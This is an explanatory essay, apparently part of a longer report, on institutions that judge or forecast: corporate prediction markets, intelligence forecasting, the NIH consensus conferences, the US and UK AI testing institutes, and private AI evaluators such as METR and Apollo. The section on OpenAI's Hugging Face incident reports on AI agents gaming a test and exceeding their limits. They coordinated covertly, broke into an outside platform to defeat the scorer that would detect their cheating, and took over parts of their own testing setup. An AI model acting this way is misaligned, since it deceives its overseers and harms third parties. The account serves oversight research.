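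Prediction markets can attract users when somebody needs the answer. Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against building an in-car vacuum and a bicycle carrier because of its traders' forecasts. At Koch, a senior manager in strategic planning started the market and invited 58 people with relevant knowledge. All but one took part, averaging 220 trades each, compared with 48 for Google's traders.

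### Gleangen

Schwarz and a few colleagues started a second Google market, Gleangen, in 2020. The pandemic had raised urgent questions for which the company had little data, and Google had many more employees than in 2005. By late 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. Any employee could propose a question, and moderators rewrote it until it had a clear answer. Google checked the forecasts on the first 200 questions that asked for a probability and found them fairly accurate.

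Employees who talked to Astral Codex Ten around that time saw no sign that executives used the results. The most popular use was working out when people would have to return to the office.

In an essay quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by the user mfro, Schwarz later concluded that his team had asked the wrong questions. The team had asked whether Google would add a language model to Gmail by spring 2023, but executives wanted to know whether Microsoft would add one to Outlook. To act on a forecast about one of Google's own projects, an executive would have to challenge its manager. Schwarz argued that forecasts about competitors have "almost none of these problems."

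He is probably right about the politics, but his solution has a drawback. Companies started these markets to collect what their own employees knew, and Google's employees know much less about Microsoft's plans than about Google's.

A commenter in the same discussion pointed out another difficulty. The traders who bet against the executive hire were right until the executives saw the price and tried harder, and then those traders lost their Goobles. Traders who learn from this will avoid questions that management can influence, and those markets will become less accurate. So when managers use a market about the company's own goals, they can drive away its best traders. Questions about competitors don't have this problem either.

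Schwarz has since extended the argument to public markets in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), which finds that many are accurate but ignored. Metaculus, a forecasting website where he was chief technology officer, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". When Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations in 2021, they drew about $8,000 of trading each, and apparently no hospital system or disease agency used them.

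### The intelligence agencies

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified networks for staff with top-secret clearance, according to R Street Institute's *What's Stirring in Prediction Markets*. *A hard look at prediction markets*, a 2008 post on the intelligence blog Kent's Imperative, had argued that analysts were unlikely to use such a market because under pressure they nearly always "fall back upon processes with which they are familiar".

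The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. IARPA graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so zero is a perfect score. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

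The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so easily that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The project found that about an hour of training improved people's scores by around 10 percent, and that some people were consistently better than others. It put these "superforecasters" together in teams, and they stayed ahead in later years.

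In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the superforecasters had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. A 2022 review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin gave good reasons to discount this figure. The comparison was between Good Judgment's best formula for combining forecasts and prices in the classified market, so the formula may account for much of the gap. Cleared staff also joined the market voluntarily, and many rarely traded.

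The classified market itself seems to have forecast well. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found it more accurate than intelligence reports on the same events. The reports used phrases such as "likely", so Stastny and Lehner had asked readers to convert the wording into probabilities. The psychologist David Mandel objected that this partly measured the readers' interpretation rather than what the analysts had believed. His objection is fair, but the study also shows a weakness in the reports, since officials reading them have to interpret the same phrases.

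The market closed around 2020. Analysts could complete every report without consulting it, and a reader of the president's daily briefing would not have noticed its absence. Trading was extra work, and promotion depended mostly on written analysis. A price also doesn't come with an explanation. An official who learns that a coup is 15 percent likely will want to know who is planning it and what would change the odds, which a written report can explain. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed officials about the market and also found that the main obstacles were bureaucratic.

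The tournaments were a research program with a planned end, so it was not a failure that they closed in 2015. But no agency made the winning methods part of its normal work. Good Judgment became a company and sold forecasts to private clients and governments.

Britain opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, as the American market was ending. It belongs to the office that sets standards for the government's intelligence assessments. Forecasters use only public information, so officials without high-level clearance can join. A year later The Economist reported that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. British analysts also have to use a standard scale in which "likely" means 55 to 75 percent, which makes their reports easier to compare with a crowd's forecast. This gives Cosmic Bazaar a better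 chance of being useful, but the published figures, like Google's, count forecasts and participants rather than decisions that changed.

### The NIH consensus conferences

In 1977 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began holding conferences to advise doctors on disputed treatments. It held about 160 in all. NIH chose a panel of a dozen or so clinicians, researchers and members of the public for each conference, excluding government employees and anyone with a financial stake or a known position on the question.

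For a day and a half, specialists presented the evidence in public and the audience asked questions. The panel then wrote its answers in private, often working late into the night. On the third morning, it read the draft aloud, heard comments, made changes and met the press. The statement was the panel's own and did not become government policy. In later years, the panel also received a systematic review of the research before the conference.

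Researchers at the RAND Corporation tested whether doctors followed the advice. In 1987 Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues reported on patient records from ten hospitals, covering care before and after several conferences. Many doctors had heard of the recommendations, but the conferences had mostly failed to change how doctors treated patients.

A later conference had better results. In 1994 a panel urged obstetricians to give steroids to women who were likely to deliver early, because the drugs help the baby's lungs mature. Laura Leviton and colleagues followed 27 hospitals. In those that received the recommendation in the usual way, the share of eligible women given steroids rose from 33 to 58 percent. In hospitals that also had local champions, reminders and feedback, it rose to 68 percent. The study had no hospitals that were unaware of the recommendation, so some of the rise may have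 happened anyway. Trials had supported the treatment for two decades, so the evidence was already strong when the panel met.

The program also survived a political fight. In January 1997 a panel found too little evidence to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties. The director of the National Cancer Institute publicly disagreed, and the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution supporting screening. The institute recommended screening two months later. NIH kept holding the conferences for another sixteen years.

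NIH retired the program after a March 2013 conference on diabetes in pregnancy. It explained that few organizations reviewed medical evidence for doctors in 1977, but many now did, including the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on screening and prevention. NIH moved on to workshops that identify research gaps, which other bodies were less likely to cover.

The explanation is believable because doctors were already using the other guidelines. But the conferences could still matter. The last panel declined to endorse a new way of diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy that would have roughly tripled the number of women diagnosed, and the American obstetricians' college kept the older method.

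The substitutes were also less independent. Medical societies write many guidelines, and the people who write them often have ties to companies. A 2011 study of American heart guidelines found that 56 percent of contributors had declared a conflict of interest. The NIH panels had excluded such people. The Preventive Services Task Force has strict rules on conflicts too, but it doesn't cover most treatments.

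### Real duplication and convenient duplication

Sponsors often say that a body duplicates others' work, because this lets them cut it without criticizing its findings. Congress said this of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although none of the suggested substitutes produced the same kind of study.

Researchers can test statistically whether one forecast makes another redundant. They fit a formula that predicts outcomes from both forecasts and see how much weight each receives. A forecast with a weight near zero adds nothing to the other. Erikson and Wlezien's finding that betting odds added nothing to the polls is a result of this kind. Cowgill and Zitzewitz ran similar tests at the three companies, and the market received more weight than the experts every time.

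A second forecast can be worth paying for even if it is no better than the first. If two forecasts have the same mean squared error and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging them halves the mean squared error. Real forecasters read the same news and make similar mistakes, but averaging still cuts the mean squared error by a fifth when the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The existence of one forecaster is therefore weak evidence that a second one is a waste of money.

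By these standards, part of today's public prediction markets looks redundant. Asterisk reports that 85 percent of the money traded on questions that help people interpret economic and political news concerns US interest rates, which futures traders and professional economists already forecast. The main advantage of prediction markets over those forecasts is that they respond faster.

People may also switch to a less accurate substitute. In Collier's interview *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz argues that chatbots are quickly reducing the value of prediction markets. Readers can ask chatbots follow-up questions, and he expects people to prefer their answers even where a market is more accurate. Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he benefits if others agree.

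Nobody can score an expert panel this way, since most of its advice can't be checked against a clear outcome. Outsiders can still ask the sponsor to name the substitute, and then check whether it answers the same questions, whether users had moved to it before the cut, and whether the people it judges control it. The NIH program does well on the first two tests and less well on the third. The classified prediction market was not redundant, since no other body was collecting forecasts from cleared staff across the agencies. It closed because it had too few users.

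Substitutes can disappear too. In 2018 the agency that had once written the back-pain guideline closed its National Guideline Clearinghouse because the database's funding had run out. Doctors had used the free database to search and compare guidelines from many organizations. ECRI, the nonprofit that had run it under contract, opened its own version a few months later.

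## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI models in early November 2023. Their staff run many tests on a model and combine the results into a finding about what it can do and how dangerous that is. Neither institute can force a company to take part or to act on a finding. Both still exist, but the American one has changed its name twice, and it lost two directors in 2026.

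### How the testing works

The institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They need a company's permission to test a model before its release, which companies give through voluntary agreements. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies that had promised Britain early access had not yet given it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes an expansion to more companies in May 2026.

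Companies also test their own models. The UK government said in its institute's founding paper that it should do its own testing because companies' tests had no common standard of quality, and because only governments could test for national security dangers, which requires very sensitive knowledge.

Testers measure ability with sets of questions and practical tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They also try to get past a model's safeguards. A typical example is the *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published by NIST, the agency that houses the American center. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The center combined many test results into one score. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 91 percent of them. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as a model that OpenAI had released six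 months earlier. It would also help develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

A score like this depends on which tests the staff include, and some tests come from outside organizations. *DualChem*, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is the first test the company Scale AI has built with the American center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tried it on about 30 models, which got about half the questions right, while the best got about two thirds. The models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale keeps the questions secret because models do better on questions that appeared in their training data.

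A high test score doesn't show that a model would help a novice make a weapon, so testers measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A simple study gives one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary tools. If 12 of 40 succeed without the model and 22 of 40 with it, the uplift is 25 percentage points, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46. In November the center asked for comments on a draft guide to such studies (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

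The company usually sees the results first and can fix problems before release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American center had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. Together the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Other agencies may also see the results. The public sees only what the institute publishes and what the company includes in its system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

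### The American institute changes hands

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that develops measurement standards. Congress has never passed a law to establish the institute, as FedScoop noted in June 2026, but has given it $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years.

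President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month, and the administration excluded the institute from an AI summit in Paris. Lewis's findings suggested that the institute was in serious danger, because no statute had established it and the presidency had just changed parties.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying of AI models a few days earlier, "we're not going to regulate it." He wanted a place where companies could voluntarily have their models checked.

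The new mission made the center the AI industry's main contact in the government. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and oppose burdensome regulation by other governments. Much of the work stayed the same. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported that a draft announcement, which used a name the department later dropped, gave the center largely its old responsibilities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited bipartisan and industry support.

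That reading was fairly accurate about the testing, which continued. But the published work shifted toward competition with China, beginning with a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word "Safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organizations, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

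### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the center, but he was out within four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. The dismissal is not in doubt, but the reason comes from press reports rather than an official statement.

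His successor was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. In May the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department then deleted the section of its website that described them and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer's main funder also pays for AI safety work, so it has a reason to want a stronger center.)

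On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

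Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on June 26 to ask that publication continue (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and argued that the center's public findings had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and helped other researchers build better tests. He referred only to "reports" of the order to stop and cited the Journal, so his letter does not confirm the order, though it is sometimes read that way.

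The center has published several things since June:

- On July 17 it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, more than five weeks after the reported order.
- In October it issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act against their operators' rules, written with two security agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). One of them is to share information about incidents publicly.
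- In November it released the draft on uplift.

So a November Associated Press story on ABC News was too broad in saying that the center has stopped publishing its research. The same story says more precisely that the center stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and that Congress began asking why in August. The GLM-5.2 assessment may have been published despite the pause because the model was Chinese, but no official has explained the exception. Losing only these reports is still serious, because the public learns nothing about a particular American model from a general guide to testing.

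Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director on July 20, three months after taking the job. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation without giving a reason, and PYMNTS cites a report that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, is the acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

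The center's second name change followed an order to the whole executive branch. In September Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The center therefore became CAISSI. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same list as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

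### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press also reported on November 8 that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two former officials who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on October 4 to coordinate AI policy, and to a study of AI risks by his council of science advisers.

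Some critics worry that political staff could soften the center's findings or hold them back to please AI companies. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in the year partly support the second view. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, the center seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline. Transformer found that this testing had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and his former AI adviser David Sacks. The center also had a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer described the center as "sidelined", though two unnamed sources said its testing was continuing as before.

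Fall's staff had technical evidence, but people who did not have to consult them made the decision. A center that reported to the White House might at least be present when such decisions are made. But an informal arrangement gives the staff no right to be heard and no protection if a finding is unwelcome. Eisenhower's science committee had influence because presidents listened to it, which is also why Nixon could end it. No one has yet documented a case of the White House changing one of the center's findings.

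### Britain's institute

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. It also has no statute of its own, so a minister could legally close it about as easily as an American commerce secretary could close CAISI.

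The British institute has a much larger budget than the American center, somewhere between $80 million and $90 million a year based on two press comparisons. The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British figure. Transformer says Britain spends almost six times as much as the American center, using a figure of about $15 million for the center this year because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

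Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate to make companies' testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Transformer noted in July 2026 that the institute still had no direct regulatory powers.

In February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. This was just after the Paris summit (ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025)). The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to dropping the work on bias. In a statement to Parliament, the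 government presented the change as part of its plan for growth, and said growth was impossible without reducing the risks of AI (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

The institute's work became narrower under its new name but no less public. It gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and in December 2025 it published a review of what it had learned about frontier models. *AI Security Institute*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes the review's finding that AI systems had overtaken PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. The Economist has called Britain "the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector".

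Companies also publish the British institute's results. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from the American center. This is decent evidence that the British testing is doing more, but companies choose what to include in these reports, and the American staff may have passed on findings that stayed private.

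The British institute is also close to its head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, whom the government appointed interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Political closeness alone therefore doesn't explain the American center's silence. In Britain these ties are public, through named posts, and ministers have so far seen the published findings as an advantage.

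This is probably partly because the leading companies are mostly American. Testing their models gives Britain influence over a technology it largely buys from abroad, and an unwelcome finding seldom embarrasses a British company. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception. An American administration has more to lose from a bad report on an American model, which could hurt an important domestic industry and help China's. That would also explain why the center kept publishing about Chinese models.

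### The international network

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Members have tested the same models together to see whether different teams get the same results, for example when the questions are in different languages.

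In late 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. It has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions on measuring AI. NIST also announced the list, so the United States has not withdrawn. The network has no power over its members, and there is little to abolish. If governments lose interest, it will probably just meet less often, as many international economic organizations do.

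The British and American institutes, the network and the American consortium all dropped "safety" from their names within about sixteen months. "Security" and "measurement" are easier to defend to people who associate "safety" with regulation or censorship. The American health research agency had dropped "policy" from its name for a similar reason.

### Has either institute ended?

| Ending | United States | Britain |
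|---|---|---|
| Repeal of its statute | No, it has none | No, it has none |
| Defunding | No, $10 million in each of three years | No |
| Legal ban | No | No |
| Closure by its owner | No | No |
| Replacement of members | The director only, in April 2026 | No known case |
| Silencing | In part, since June 2026 | No |
| New name and mission | Name twice, mission once | Once |
| Absorption | No, but other agencies now run the classified cyber tests | No |

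Whether the American center has survived depends on how survival is defined. It would count as surviving on Lewis's list because it is still in NIST and still tests models. A researcher who treats every change of name as an end would record two endings in three years. Gray's method of comparing an organization with its own past would show that the center still writes guidance but publishes less about the models people use. This last description seems the most accurate.

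The survival of both institutions under a new governing party is evidence of strength, and so is the companies' attitude. Surgeons and device makers fought the bodies that judged their work, but OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. Olson's argument about concentrated losses predicts resistance only when a finding causes someone a loss. A voluntary test is a small burden on a company and may catch a flaw before its customers do. A single federal center is also more convenient than separate inquiries by several agencies or states. The companies' support might not last if a bad result could delay a release.

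Politicians of both parties have also supported the center. In late June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write it into law, in a bill that would authorize $20 million a year (Roll Call, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", since it competes with private companies for experts (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for that amount. She is likely to lead the committee in the next Congress (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, 2026).

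Kratsios, however, wants something narrower than Obernolte does. At an earlier hearing covered by MeriTalk, he said the center should focus on standards because that is what NIST does best. More money for standards would not necessarily bring back public evaluations. The Office of Technology Assessment also had admirers in both parties, but they were not numerous or determined enough to save it in 1995.

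No public evidence shows that a particular finding offended the administration, so the center's case differs from that of the vaccine committee, whose recommendations Kennedy wanted to change. The center's main weakness, like that of Google's prediction markets, is that decision-makers could ignore it. The June order added another weakness by giving the classified cyber tests to agencies with far more money and better access to the president. If those agencies come to do most of the testing that matters, officials could plausibly describe the center's remaining tests as duplication, even though nobody outside the government can read the classified results.

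Congress can fix CAISI's funding more easily than its lack of disclosure, because Commerce officials could still keep its evaluations private if its budget grew.

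## Private AI evaluators, forecasters and company oversight boards

Legislatures don't vote on the budgets of private bodies that test AI models or forecast AI progress, so these bodies avoid much of the politics that has weakened CAISI. A third-party evaluator, which tests models it did not build, still needs AI companies to give it access and donors or clients to pay its staff. An oversight board inside a company lasts only as long as the company wants it. Forecasting bodies need funders and human forecasters whose knowledge an AI system can't supply more cheaply.

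### Who pays the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never taken money from an AI company, but it uses a lot of free access to their models.

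METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. This probably costs METR a lot in donations, since many of the people who care most about its work and can afford to give are employed by those companies.

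Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend, charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as evaluators in older industries do. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving the charity that had hosted it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

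Apollo's rules stop a client from buying a particular result, but Apollo may still worry about the next contract. METR has no contract to lose, but it needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and does no lobbying, has worked for both companies and governments. It has done model evaluations for xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic and consulting for the British government. An undisclosed sponsor caused it trouble in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that a new model had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch then revealed that OpenAI had paid for the set and could see most of it, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more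 open. OpenAI may well have achieved the score honestly, but outsiders had to take its word for that.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR sent two of its staff, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They took no payment.

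OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how about 1,200 of them found each other through a shared file store, which they used as a message board. Within four hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem in the test. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting the cheating. Early press accounts had said the agents broke in to get the answers, so the outside team corrected the public story on an important point.

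Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because the first data proved inadequate and OpenAI let them return twice. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the message boards that agents had been using in training since May. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

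OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report. METR said that, apart from redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an article on the blog of the Italian technology company noze, notes that nobody outside OpenAI has examined the events of July 19, when agents took over some of the machinery running their own tests.

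Another limitation was that the investigators had AI agents read most of the transcripts because they were so long. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the episode, and METR said it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. OpenAI provided the model usage for free, worth about $400,000 at public prices.

Fortune (2026) summarized critics who asked why METR got so little time and so narrow a subject. The criticism is fair, though it applies to OpenAI more than to METR. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, and METR saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' private reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see. But OpenAI chose the week and the questions, and it could decline to invite anyone next time without announcing anything. METR would still have its staff, donors and website, so a register of closures would not record the loss of access.

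### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In their open letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

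ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It called their conduct a breach of trust and gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, they were not the source of a leak to the press, and Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

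Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about what information can be shared outside it, and evaluators accept this. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that it applies to its own information, including information about its relationships with AI companies. Korbak could have broken a sensible rule while doing useful work. But OpenAI has not named the rule, so other employees don't know how to avoid breaking it.

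The effect on evaluators may be much the same whoever is right. An evaluator on site for six days depends on employees to explain which data exist, which are missing and what a strange log entry means. If those employees think they could lose their jobs for a frank answer, they will give approved answers, and the evaluator will learn less without knowing what it has missed. No one has reported this happening to METR, whose list of recent work includes a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

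### Boards and teams inside companies

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year to advise it on the ethics of AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than two thousand Google employees petitioned to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On April 4 Google cancelled the council, saying it could not function as planned, and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

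The council ended before it gave any advice. Google had tried to include a range of political opinion, which American law requires of federal advisory committees, but its own staff rejected the membership it chose. No rule settled who was entitled to choose the members or hear objections, and cancelling the council was less trouble for Google than continuing the argument.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a more useful board. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and the company agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Nine days after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine members,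 most of the board, resigned a few days later. Axon had already paused the project when they announced their resignations.

The resignations destroyed the board but probably helped to stop the drones. Its members could not veto a product, and Smith had just gone ahead without them. Their one strong power was to resign publicly, and they could use it only once. They had outside careers, so they could leave more easily than most employees.

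OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, made up of employees, in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

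OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Leike blamed the company's priorities, complaining that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received most of the promised computing power. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had dismissed two team members over alleged leaks. John Schulman, who took over the alignment research, left for Anthropic that August. The team had lost its protector because of the failed attempt to remove Altman, and without that protector it could not make the company keep its promise.

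OpenAI has reorganized in this way again. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, says that in August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Spreading safety work across a company can be sensible, because researchers who build a model may take safety more seriously when it is their own job, but it also leaves nobody whose main task is to object. An outsider can't tell from an announcement whether the change has strengthened or weakened safety work.

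### A host that stopped cooperating

Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024, although the institute had always had willing donors. The foundation Open Philanthropy committed about £13 million to it in 2018. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It was mainly a research center, but it also helped run a widely quoted 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task.

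The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. It said in its closing statement that the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The researcher Anders Sandberg wrote in the final report that the institute's fast and flexible way of working clashed with the faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions. Both accounts come from the institute's staff. Oxford said only that it regularly considers how best to organize its research.

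The hiring freeze began more than two years before the public learned of a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s and apologized for in January 2023. Some people connected the email with the closure, and it may have made the faculty less willing to relent. Donors could not help, because a university controls its own posts and a grant is of little use to a center that may not spend it on staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started inside the institute, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit and still operates.

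### Forecasters against bots

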